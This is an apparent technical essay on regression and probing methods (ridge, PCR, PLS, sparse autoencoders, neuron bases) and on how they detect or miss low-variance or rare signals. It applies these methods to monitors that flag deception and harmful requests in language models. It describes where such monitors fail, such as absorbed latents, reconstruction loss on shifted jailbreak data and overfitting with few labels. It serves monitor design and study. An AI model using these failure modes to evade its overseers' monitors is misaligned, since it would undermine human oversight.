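The two temperatures from the previous section provide a small test. Their components have variances of 1.98 and 0.02, and the noiseless response is the first component plus five times the second. Their covariances with it are 1.98 and 5 × 0.02 = 0.1.

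| Method | Weights on the two components | Variance of the response explained |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1, 5 | 100% |
| Ridge, λ = 0.02 | 0.99, 2.5 | 95% |
| Ridge, λ = 0.2 | 0.91, 0.45 | 84% |
| PLS, one component | proportional to 1.98, 0.1 | 80.2% |
| PCR, one component | 1, 0 | 79.8% |

One-component PLS uses the response, but here it does hardly better than PCR. It maximises covariance with the response, and covariance is correlation multiplied by spread, so PLS also favours high-variance components, though less strongly than PCR does.

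Least squares comes first in the table because the example has no noise and the covariances are exact. The order was reversed in one of Stone and Brooks's examples, which had 13 stretches of Minnesota road and nine predictors of the accident rate. Least squares had a cross-validated R² of −12, so its squared errors were 13 times those of predicting the mean. PCR with one component did best, at 0.65.

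### The wheat-protein dispute

Ridge regression was a popular remedy for correlated predictors by the early 1980s. Fearn (1983), in *A Misuse of Ridge Regression in the Calibration of a Near Infrared Reflectance Instrument*, presented a case where it was unsuitable even though the predictors were highly correlated. The data were readings at six wavelengths from wheat samples with known protein content, 24 for calibration and 26 for validation. The useful information lay in the low-variance components, which are the directions with small eigenvalues.

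Fearn later wrote out the reason in a comment on Stone and Brooks's paper. Along a component with variance vₖ,

ridge weight = least-squares weight × vₖ/(vₖ + λ)

In ridge regression, a penalty equal to a component's variance halves the component's weight, and a penalty nine times the variance cuts it to a tenth. A component with a much larger variance keeps almost all of its weight under the same penalty. If the large components reflect particle size and the small ones reflect protein, ridge regression suppresses the components needed to measure protein.

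The least-squares weights that Stone and Brooks obtained from the first 12 of Fearn's samples fit this explanation. The weights are 0.31, 0.02, 0.01, −0.44, 0.02 and 0.14. They add up to only 0.06, so the formula mostly measures differences between wavelengths, and a shift common to all six readings nearly cancels out. Raising all six readings by 10 units would change the predicted protein by 0.6 percentage points, while raising the first and lowering the fourth by 10 units each would change it by 7.5.

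Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard, who had introduced ridge regression in 1970, defended it with Roger Hoerl in a 1985 reply to Fearn, *Practical Use of Ridge Regression: A Challenge Met*. Stone and Brooks report that they also found that the correlations between the six readings and protein reversed between the calibration and validation samples. A calibration that relied on the overall level of the readings could therefore have predicted in the wrong direction on those validation samples.

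Stone and Brooks had a similar problem. Their best formula had a cross-validated error of 0.29 percentage points on the 12 samples they used, compared with 0.36 for least squares, but its error on new samples was 0.45. They attributed most of the increase to bias, since Fearn's results suggested a random error of only about 0.2. The average reading had jumped from 264 to 299 even between the two halves of Fearn's 24 calibration samples. Stone and Brooks acknowledged that Hoerl and colleagues, and another group led by Tormod Næs, had avoided a bias of this size.

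The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Ridge regression with λ = 0 is least squares, so a small enough penalty can't do much harm. Fearn's objection applies to penalties large enough to shrink the small components substantially, and to the belief that correlated predictors alone are a good reason to use a penalty.

Later wheat data don't settle the matter. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2010), in *Study on the application of ridge regression to near-infrared spectroscopy quantitative analysis*, fitted a ridge calibration to 44 wheat samples and predicted the protein of 22 others with an average relative error of 1.5%. For wheat with 12% protein, that is an error of about 0.2 percentage points, so ridge regression can work for this task. *Data Transforms in Chemometric Calibrations Part 4B* (2024), a column in the magazine Spectroscopy, reports less encouraging results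 for ground wheat, where the fit worsened steadily as the penalty λ grew, became erratic above 0.001, and eventually lost all predictive value. But these results describe the fit to the calibration samples, where least squares has the smallest squared error by definition. They show how quickly a penalty can remove the signal, but not which penalty would best predict new samples.

How the readings are expressed may matter more than the choice of method. Stone and Brooks tried three versions of the same 12 samples.

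| Form of the six readings | Components in the best formula | Cross-validated R² |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 5 | 0.947 |
| Their average, and five differences from it | 4 | 0.958 |
| The same, scaled to equal variances | 2 | 0.960 |

Least squares scored 0.939. With the data in their original form, the best formula needed almost every component, as expected if the small components carry the information. Removing the average and rescaling gave the differences as much variance as the average, and two components were then enough.

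### The same penalty in a probe

Logistic probes for language models often have the same L2 penalty, so they have a milder form of the weakness Fearn described. A weight b on a component with variance v changes the score by b√v when the activation moves one standard deviation along that component. To change the score by one unit, b must be 1/√v, which gives a penalty of λ/v. With the two temperatures, the penalty is therefore 99 times as large for the difference as for the sum. A probe trained with labels can find a low-variance signal, but the penalty shifts weight toward high-variance signals when those also predict the labels.

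This bias is likely to be strongest when labels are scarce, because a probe with thousands of weights and few examples usually needs a heavy penalty. A heavy enough penalty turns a linear probe trained with squared-error loss back into the plain difference vector.

Estimation error adds to the problem. Suppose the response is just the difference between the two temperatures. Its exact covariances with T₁ and T₂ are 0.02 and −0.02, so the first PLS direction is exactly right. The response's covariance with the small component is 0.028. Its covariance with the large component is zero, but an estimate from only 30 days of records has a standard error of √(1.98 × 0.04/30) = 0.051. The estimated direction will therefore often point mainly along the sum of the temperatures, which doesn't help predict the response. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of 0.028 would take about 2,500 days of records.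 A difference vector computed from a few examples can go wrong in the same way, because chance differences between the two groups are largest where activations vary most.

One remedy is to rescale the activations before applying the penalty, so that all directions have similar variance. This requires only unlabelled activations, which a language model can supply in whatever quantity is needed. But rescaling also amplifies directions that contain only noise. Stone and Brooks predicted the ethanol content of 11 mixtures from 101 wavelengths, and the wavelengths that varied most were the informative ones. Scaling every wavelength to the same variance made the best cross-validated R² fall "dramatically", to 0.951.

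### How PCR and PLS compare

PLS has little predictive advantage over PCR when both methods can use as many components as they need, even though PLS uses the response to build its components. The difference is clearer when comparing only the first components. In a two-variable illustration in Mosleth and Liland (2024), *General Effect Modelling (GEM)*, the first PLS component predicts the response better than the first principal component, which recovers the predictors better.

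Wentzell and Vega Montoto (2003), in *Comparison of principal components regression and partial least squares regression*, simulated the spectra of mixtures with many chemical constituents. They varied the noise, the correlation between spectra, the number of constituents, their concentrations, and the number of calibration samples. Partial least squares almost always needed fewer components than principal components regression, but the two methods' prediction errors did not differ significantly, except where the researchers artificially limited the number of components.

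Stone and Brooks's real data show much the same thing. In predicting the heat given off by 13 cement samples from four variables, PLS and PCR both reached a cross-validated R² of 0.972 with three components. In predicting the fat content of 39 pieces of biscuit dough from measurements at 601 wavelengths, both did best with 18 components, where PLS scored 0.965 and PCR 0.956.

The agreement has a mathematical reason. Both methods must give the same answer once they have used every available component, because they then fit least squares to the same information. The statistician Inge Helland, commenting on Stone and Brooks, described a stronger result. If the covariances are known exactly and only m principal components are related to the response, PLS with m components and PCR with those m components both give the best linear prediction.

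However, PCR has to be able to reach those m components. Rimal, Almøy and Sæbø (2019) tested this in *Comparison of Multi-response Prediction Methods* by simulating data sets of 100 samples, with 20 or 250 predictors and four responses, in which either components 1 to 4 or components 5 to 8 were relevant. The components' variances fell slowly in half of the designs and quickly in the others. By their formula, components 5 to 8 hold about 25% of the variance when it falls slowly but less than 3% when it falls quickly. Combining these settings with four levels of correlation between the responses gave 32 designs, and they ran each method on 50 simulated data sets per design.

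PCR needed an average of three to five components to reach its smallest error when components 1 to 4 were relevant, and five to eight when components 5 to 8 were relevant. Both PCR and PLS predicted worse in the second case, especially when the variances fell quickly, so supervision did not fully protect PLS when the signal had low variance. Across the experiment, the choice of method affected the number of components more than it affected the prediction error.

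Rimal and colleagues also tested envelope methods, which estimate the relevant directions by maximum likelihood. These methods generally had smaller errors and needed only one to three components, though they occasionally failed badly when the predictors were highly correlated. Envelope methods can't handle more predictors than samples, so for the 250-predictor designs the researchers first reduced the data to the principal components that held 97.5% of the variance. In the designs with quickly falling variances, five components exceed that threshold, so this unsupervised step could discard three of the four relevant components before the supervised method began.

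On real data, no method was consistently the most accurate. Rimal and colleagues predicted the fat, sucrose, flour and water content of biscuit dough from measurements at 700 wavelengths, with 40 samples for training and 32 for testing. A different method had the smallest test error for each ingredient.

Principal components regression (PCR) can need fewer components if they are chosen by their relation to the response. In the cement data, a standard statistics program selected the first and third components. Stone and Brooks found that the resulting formula was close to the best one, which used the first three, while the usual two-component version, which uses the first two, would have been quite different. Fearn objected in the discussion that papers promoting new methods often use PCR without this kind of selection and then report that it did worse.

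Tormod Næs doubted that anyone could improve much on ordinary principal component regression, even when a component with little variance matters. If the calibration samples hardly vary along a direction, they give little information about its effect, and predictions that depend on it will usually be poor. In that case Næs would rather not predict at all. A monitor's designer could collect examples that vary more along the relevant direction, such as honest and deceptive answers to the same questions.

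Ildiko Frank and Jerome Friedman made the strongest case for ridge regression in the same discussion. In a large simulation study by Frank, ridge regression, PLS and PCR performed similarly and all did far better than least squares, with ridge regression ahead in every situation, sometimes only slightly. They argued that PLS and PCR do well to the extent that they behave like ridge regression. Their theoretical argument assumes that nothing is known in advance about the direction of the true weights. In Fearn's example, something is known about that direction. Particle size shifts all the readings together, so the protein signal is likely to lie in the contrasts between them. Stone and Brooks asked whether Frank had chosen the simulated cases to resemble real data, a question that needs an answer before anyone applies the result to wheat or language models.

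All these studies computed the principal components from the same samples they used for calibration. Someone with millions of unlabelled activations could estimate the components far more accurately. This would make PCR more stable, but it would not move the signal into larger components.

### Separating groups that do not differ

A supervised method can also find a signal where none exists. Chemists often use PLS discriminant analysis, which is PLS with group labels as the response, to look for differences between groups such as healthy and sick patients. When there are far more measurements per sample than samples, the method will separate even randomly assigned groups.

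This happens easily with the difference vector. Suppose 20 examples are each a list of p independent random numbers with a variance of 1, and we randomly assign ten to each group. Each entry of the difference vector then has a variance of 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2, so the vector's length is about √(0.2p). This is also the gap between the two groups' mean scores along the vector. The gap grows with p, but the standard deviation of the scores within each group stays at √0.9, or about 0.95.

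| Numbers per example | Gap between the groups' mean scores | AUROC on the same 20 examples | AUROC on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | about 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 4.5 | over 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 4,000 | 28 | 1 | 0.5 |

With 4,000 numbers, the gap is about 30 times the spread within each group, and a plot of the scores would show two tight, distant clusters. The effect is smaller in real activations because their entries are correlated, but a probe's performance on its own training examples is still almost worthless as evidence. A single principal component is much safer because its direction doesn't depend on the labels, so the gap between random groups of ten would typically be less than half a standard deviation.

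Choosing features from a large dictionary brings back the danger of matching the labels by chance. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 examples into two groups of ten, so a random feature with no ties has a 2 in 184,756 chance of ranking one group entirely above the other. Among half a million such features, about five would do so by chance. Latents in a sparse autoencoder are usually off, which makes perfect separation by chance less common, but anyone who uses labels to select latents still has to account for the number of candidates.

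In the discussion of Stone and Brooks's paper, Lars Ståhle reported that his group had developed a version of PLS that used cross-validation to tune a separate setting for every predictor. For many data sets with fewer than 20 samples, the results became "seriously pathological", with a minute share of the predictors' variance explaining almost all of the variance in the response. Cross-validation had not prevented the overfitting because the method used it to choose so many settings. Stone and Brooks replied that with so few samples, the number of settings should be small.

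The general safeguard is to test a detector on examples that had no part in building it. Selecting wavelengths or latents with all the labels and then cross-validating only the final classifier breaks this rule, because the held-out examples have already influenced the selection. Each fold has to repeat the whole procedure, including any selection. If cross-validation also chooses the number of components or the penalty, a second cross-validation wrapped around the first can estimate the error of the complete procedure. Mevik and Cederkvist, in *Mean squared error of prediction (MSEP) estimates*, compared six ways of estimating prediction error and favoured leave-one-out cross-validation and a form of the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data.

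Another check is a permutation test, in which the researcher shuffles the labels many times, repeats the whole procedure for each shuffle, and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a result as good as the real ones. A small sample limits how low the p-value can go. Eight replies, four deceptive and four honest, can be labelled in only 70 ways, so even a perfect detector can't achieve a p-value below 1/70, or about 1.4%.

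Neither check guards against a change in the data. Stone and Brooks's wheat formula passed cross-validation with an error of 0.29 but had an error of 0.45 on later samples.

### Methods in between

Several methods use labels to guide the choice of directions without relying on them completely. Vigneau and colleagues (1997) combined PCR with a ridge penalty in *Principal Component Regression, Ridge Regression and Ridge Principal Component Regression in Spectroscopy Calibration*. Qannari and El Ghaziri proposed multiplying the least-squares weight on each component by that component's variance raised to a power between 0, which gives least squares, and 1, which gives one-component PLS. At a power of ½, the weight on the temperature difference falls by a factor of 10 relative to the weight on the sum, compared with 99 for one-component PLS.

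Other proposals use knowledge about variation unrelated to the response. The chemometrician Harald Martens suggested using repeated measurements of the same sample to estimate which directions to avoid, since any differences between the measurements must be noise. Mosleth and Liland estimate the effect of each known influence on the data and remove the unwanted effects before applying PLS or another method. In a study of a disease, for example, they can remove the effect of the patients' ages. The designer of a deception monitor could treat topic or formality the same way if the training examples are labeled for them.

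Supervised principal components, a method Eric Bair and colleagues introduced in 2006 for data such as gene measurements, starts with the supervised step. It ranks the predictors by how strongly each one relates to the response, keeps those above a threshold chosen by cross-validation, and computes principal components from them. A regression on the first component or first few then gives the prediction. The standard recipe for an SAE probe similarly ranks features one at a time and discards most of them. Supervised principal components works well when many predictors are irrelevant and the relevant ones vary together, because the screening keeps irrelevant variation from dominating the components.

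It would still fail on the difference between the two temperatures. Each temperature has a correlation of 0.1 with the difference, one positive and one negative, so screening keeps both or neither. If it keeps both, the first component is their sum, which doesn't predict the difference. PLS avoids this, given enough data, because it uses the signs of the covariances as well as their sizes.

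## What sparse autoencoders keep and lose

Principal component regression misses a signal when it drops the small component containing that signal. An SAE has no fixed cutoff of this kind, and its larger dictionary can represent the difference between two temperatures as well as their sum. But its training also ignores the labels, so a signal can remain in the reconstruction error, be too weak to activate a latent, be spread over several latents, or have no latent that matches the signal's direction.

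### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE with a limited number of active latents can't rebuild an activation exactly. Deshpande (2026) notes in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that squared error measures only how far the reconstruction is from the original, not whether a probe could still read a given signal from it. Two SAEs with the same error and sparsity can therefore preserve different signals.

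Deshpande compared this with a criterion that preserves the predictions of ridge-regression probes, averaged over all possible targets. To make the mathematics tractable, the analysis replaces the SAE with a simpler bottleneck that keeps a fixed number of directions. Dropping a direction with variance v then costs

v under squared error, and (v/(v + λ))² under the probe criterion,

where λ is the ridge penalty. For the two temperatures, whose components have variances of 1.98 and 0.02, squared error makes the sum 99 times as costly to drop as the difference. With λ = 0.02, the probe criterion gives costs of 0.98 and 0.25, a ratio of about 4. The order is still the same, so an engineer who knows nothing about the target should keep the sum. The difference becomes the better choice only if targets that depend on it get about four times the weight of targets that depend on the sum.

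Deshpande then added the probe criterion to the training loss of SAEs for the small language model GPT-2. In three pairs of training runs, this reduced the distortion of probe predictions by 10.6% to 11.4% without increasing reconstruction error. So ordinary training had lost some readable signals that an equally sparse SAE could have kept. Distortion fell only on average, and some signals became harder to read. In a test on another model, probes restricted to a few latents did no better.

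Smith and colleagues measured the loss in a study of harmful requests. They trained one probe on the raw activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B model and another on the same activations after an SAE had rebuilt them. They used an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, and versions of it they had finetuned on chat data. The table shows how much AUROC fell when the probe used the reconstruction.

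| SAE | Training data | Ordinary test data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The probe on raw activations had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the shifted data, which contained new prompt sources and new jailbreaks. The other probe's AUROC was 0.048 lower, so it ranked about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with one in 1,000 for the probe on raw activations. Finetuning removed only about a fifth of this loss.

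The problem barely showed up on the ordinary test data. The SAE may have discarded the part of the signal that holds up on new data but kept other cues that were good enough for familiar prompts. Or it may have kept that part in a weaker form, so the probe learned to rely on something else. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers warn that their setup may be noisy.

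### A good score from one large component

SAE developers often report the share of variance that a reconstruction explains. This figure can be high even when the SAE has lost much of what a monitor might need. Delisle and Tan (2026) examined ten language models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and found that the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer. The cause is massive activations, extremely large values that appear in a few dimensions, mostly at a few token positions. Models use them to create attention sinks, tokens that draw attention from the rest of the text largely regardless of its content.

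In Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside the first component. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of that remainder. Most information about a text's subject or intent probably lies in the remainder, since the first component depends so little on the text.

Massive activations also affect which latents seem important. Researchers often rank latents by how much a model's predictions worsen when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 latents had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. An SAE can rebuild the large component from many different groups of latents, and each training run produces a different group. In three of the models, the SAE used nearly all of its 64 active latents to rebuild this one component on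 tokens with massive activations.

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the first component before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 latents then had a match in another run, compared with 4% to 39.5% before. The error in the rest of the activation fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by up to 4.9% in the other models. But the accuracy of probes that used 20 latents to classify a text's sentiment, topic or emotion changed by less than one percentage point on average.

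The problem also varies between published dictionaries. In Gemma Scope, the unexplained share outside the first component was only 1.02 to 1.05 times the overall share, so massive activations are unlikely to explain Smith and colleagues' result.

### Weak signals and the activation threshold

An SAE may have a latent for the right concept and still fail to switch it on. Suppose that an activation contains a concept with strength s, and that the SAE has a latent pointing exactly along the concept's direction, at right angles to everything else. The latent's strength f contributes

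(s − f)² + λf

to the training loss, where λ is the sparsity penalty. This is smallest when f = s − λ/2, or when f = 0 if s is below λ/2. With λ = 1, the ideal encoder turns a concept of strength 2 into 1.5 and a concept of strength 0.4 into nothing. If the penalty is instead a fixed charge of λ for every active latent, strong concepts keep their full strength, but those with s² below λ still disappear. A TopK SAE has no fixed threshold, so whether it keeps a concept depends on how many others are stronger in the same activation.

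An SAE drops weak latents separately for each input, whereas principal component regression removes the same directions from every input. An SAE can therefore keep a concept that is strong in a few activations, as long as training has produced a latent for it, which may not happen if the concept is very rare. It is worse at keeping a concept that is always faint. A probe applies a threshold only after summing its inputs, so it can combine faint evidence from many directions.

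In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested latents as detectors on a task with a known answer, the first letter of a word. They trained a logistic probe for each letter on activations from the model Gemma-2-2B, then found the latent in each Gemma Scope SAE whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. In the SAEs with the fewest active latents, the letter detectors tended to have high precision (most of the words they flagged started with the letter) but low recall. SAEs with more active latents tended to have low precision but high recall, and no SAE's latents matched the probes.

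### Splitting and absorption

Some of the missed words contained a strong signal that had gone to another latent. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves for a simple case that reconstruction error alone can't reveal this. Suppose a dictionary has two latents at right angles, with strengths z₁ and z₂, and only z₁ carries the signal. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives a dictionary with strengths (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, up to sign. The reconstruction is identical for every input, and a probe on both latents can recover z₁ by adding them. But if z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated and equally variable, each new latent has a correlation of only 0.71 with the signal.

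The sparsity penalty discourages this particular rotation, because a concept that needed one latent now needs two. But it doesn't guarantee one latent per concept. In feature splitting, a larger SAE divides a concept among several more specific latents. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase L and another for words starting with a capital L. A probe on both latents recognised the letter much better than a probe on either one.

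Splitting a behaviour between two latents does little harm, but finer splitting can cancel out the SAE's expected advantage when labels are scarce. Suppose a behaviour splits evenly among 20 latents and each positive example activates only one of them. A detector that uses a single latent then finds 5% of cases. The standard recipe ranks latents by the difference in their mean activation between positive and negative examples, and splitting cuts that difference to a twentieth for each latent. Ten positive examples can reveal at most ten of the 20 latents.

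Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a specific concept always occurs with a more general one, as the word "short" always occurs with "starts with S". Let the general concept have direction p and the specific one direction c, where p and c are orthogonal unit vectors, and let an activation be p + c. The SAE can represent this activation in two ways.

| | Active latents | Penalty | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
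| Separate latents for p and c | 2, each with strength 1 | 2λ | 0 |
| One latent along (p + c)/√2 | 1, with strength √2 | 1.41λ | 0 |

Using the single latent gives a lower loss, so training favours it. The general latent then switches on for every word starting with S except "short". Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with four concepts in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one concept could occur only together with a more general one, the latent for the specific concept absorbed the general one.

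In Gemma-2-2B, one latent recognised words starting with S fairly well but stayed off for "short", while another responded to variants of that word. The "short" latent was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe for S, but it was about five times as strong on this word, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. That effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of the latent that lay along the probe's direction.

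Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the SAEs' size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, notes that absorption can also be partial, with the general latent weakly active while other latents compensate.

A latent that seems to represent deception could likewise stay off for a common type of deception that has its own latent. An engineer who reads the texts that activate the general latent most strongly would miss this, because the exceptions aren't among them. The signal is still in the reconstruction, so a probe that uses all the latents can recover it, given labelled examples of the exceptions. For the same reason, absorption can't explain Smith and colleagues' result for reconstructed activations, although it may have contributed to the poorer performance of their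 probes on a few latents.

### When the learned directions are wrong

The SAE may also have learned the wrong directions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that this is the main obstacle. They start from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Many combinations of concepts could then produce the same activation, but if only a few concepts are active at once, there may be just one sparse combination that fits.

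Compressed sensing is the mathematical theory of when a sparse combination can be recovered in this way. For N possible concepts, of which k are active, recovery with a suitable non-linear method takes a number of dimensions on the order of

k ln(N/k)

if the directions are random enough. Recovering all the concepts with weighted sums, as linear probes do, takes on the order of

(k²/ln k) ln(N/k)

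For a million concepts with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. Many language models have about 4,000, which is enough for non-linear recovery but not for linear recovery. These estimates depend heavily on how many concepts are active.

| Active concepts, out of a million | Dimensions for non-linear recovery | Dimensions for linear recovery |
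|---|---|---|
| 30 | 310 | 2,800 |
| 100 | 920 | 20,000 |
| 300 | 2,400 | 128,000 |

These figures use 1 for the unknown constants in both formulas. The paper's simulations suggest a value of about 2 for non-linear recovery, which would double the figures in the middle column. The linear formula is also for recovering every concept, while a monitor may need only one.

A probe for one concept can still fail, as a small example shows. Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) in a two-dimensional activation. At most two are active at once, and their strengths are never negative. Suppose also that the training data for concept 1 contain only two combinations of concepts, each with strengths of 1.

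| Active concepts | Activation | Concept 1 present? | Score along (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (training) | (1, 1) | yes | 3 |
| 2 and 3 (training) | (−1, 0) | no | −2 |
| 1 and 3 (new) | (0, −1) | yes | −1 |

The difference vector is (2, 1) and the threshold is 0.5, so the probe misses concept 1 in the new combination. More varied training data would help with these three points, but no linear probe can be right for all possible concept strengths. Activations that contain concept 1 fill 225 of the 360 degrees around the origin, and a straight boundary can't separate that region from the rest. A sparse method given the three directions correctly identifies concept 1, because adding concepts 1 and 3 is the only allowed way to make (0, −1).

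Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 concepts. During training, the target concept appeared only with concepts from one half of the list, and in the shifted test only with concepts from the other half. They compared linear probes and several kinds of SAE with FISTA, an algorithm that finds a sparse combination for each activation separately. FISTA starts with all strengths at zero, then repeatedly adjusts them together to reduce the reconstruction error and sets the smallest to zero. An SAE's encoder instead estimates the strengths in a single pass.

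When FISTA was given the true directions, a classifier trained on its output was about 97% accurate on new combinations of concepts, regardless of the number of concepts. The activations therefore contained enough information to solve the task. When FISTA also had to learn the directions, the classifier was 92% accurate with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it was less accurate than the probe with more concepts. Classifiers on SAE latents had no consistent advantage over probes on raw activations.

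To test whether the encoder was the main problem, the researchers kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. Recovery barely improved. The correlation between true and estimated concept strengths stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4 for most SAEs, while FISTA with directions it had learned itself reached 0.75 to 0.95 when there were few enough concepts. The SAEs' directions had the right length but pointed the wrong way. With 5,000 concepts, the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was 0.2 to 0.35, both for the SAEs and for FISTA with its own learned directions.

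With 100 concepts, TopK SAEs were an exception. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and about half of the latents they switched on were correct. With 5,000 concepts, only 3% were correct. More training data didn't help the SAEs much. With 100 concepts, the alternative method recovered the strengths almost perfectly from 1,000 examples, while the SAEs' correlation never exceeded about 0.45 with up to 100,000 examples.

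The evidence from real language models is much weaker. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for the alternative method, 95.6% for a probe on raw activations and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. No public test withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so these tasks can't reveal the failure seen in the simulations. Smith and colleagues' linear probe had a nearly perfect AUROC on new jailbreaks, which suggests the geometry that makes linear probes fail isn't a serious problem for every safety task.

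### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

If learning the directions is the main difficulty, one alternative is to use directions the model already has. Each layer has a component called the MLP, which contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activation in proportion to how strongly it fires. Researchers largely turned from neurons to SAEs because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a pattern the superposition hypothesis seemed to explain.

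Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that this problem looks smaller when you consider what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to questions about both password-cracking software and the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

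*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) rejects superposition as the explanation for the best-known examples of mixed neurons. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and another 7% have two related ones. The exact share depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. If Cammarata is right, the argument for needing a very large learned dictionary is weaker, and so is the compressed-sensing argument against linear probes.

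*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested whether a model depends on only a few neurons at a time. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token through a selection of specialised subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of those subnetworks' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But a small share of a large model's neurons is still a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

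Monitoring neurons directly avoids the errors of a learned dictionary, but an engineer still has to find the relevant neurons, and a behaviour may be spread over many of them. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labels.

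## How rare a behaviour can be and still be learned without labels

A dictionary can also lack the right direction because the behaviour hardly ever occurred in the unlabelled data. For principal components, at least in a simple case, a formula gives the frequency below which a behaviour is too rare to learn.

### How much variance a rare behaviour adds

Suppose that harmless activations are random noise in d dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction. The behaviour occurs with probability p, and when it does, it shifts the activation by a distance s along a fixed direction. The variance along that direction is then

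1 + p(1 − p)s²

The added term is the one in Chang's formula for two groups. Every direction perpendicular to the shift still has a variance of 1, so with unlimited data the first principal component would point in the behaviour's direction, however rare the behaviour was.

A shift of s = 10 is large enough that someone who knew the direction could put a threshold at 5 and misclassify fewer than one activation in a million in either class. The shift would add 25 to the variance if half the activations showed the behaviour, but only 0.01 if 1 in 10,000 did.

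### The threshold for principal components

In a finite sample, even pure noise varies more in some directions than in others. The largest sample variance of pure noise is about (1 + √(d/N))², where N is the number of activations. Principal components find the behaviour only if it stands out from these chance differences, which requires

p(1 − p)s² > √(d/N), or equivalently N > d/(p(1 − p)s²)²

Statisticians call this setting a spiked covariance model and the threshold the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the left-hand side as a signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise in each direction. Below the threshold, the estimated direction is nearly at right angles to the true one when d and N are large, according to *Sparse PCA via Covariance Thresholding* (2013).

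For d = 4,096 and s = 10, the formula gives these minimum sample sizes.

| Frequency of the behaviour | Unlabelled activations needed | Occurrences among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,200 | 42 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 410,000 | 410 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 41 million | 4,100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 410 billion | 410,000 |

The required sample grows 100-fold if the behaviour is ten times rarer, and 16-fold if the shift is half as large. Google DeepMind trained the larger Gemma Scope SAEs on 8 billion tokens, about a fiftieth of the figure in the last row.

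The estimate improves quickly above the threshold. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the squared cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions as

c² = (1 − γ/b²)/(1 + γ/b)

where γ = d/N and b = p(1 − p)s². At a frequency of 1 in 10,000, doubling the sample from 41 million to 82 million raises c from about 0 to 0.71, which is enough for almost perfect detection of a shift this large. For real samples the change is less abrupt. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points out that with fixed d and N there is no exact cut-off, only a growing probability of losing the direction as the noise increases.

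### What a few labels change

Now suppose someone has labelled n positive examples and has so many harmless activations that their mean is almost exact. Each entry of the difference vector has an error with a variance of 1/n, so the errors add about d/n to its squared length. Its cosine similarity with the true direction is therefore about

c = s/√(s² + d/n)

Along the difference vector, the two class means are s·c apart and each class has a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is Φ(s·c/√2), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

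| Labelled positives | Cosine similarity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.84 | over 0.99999 |

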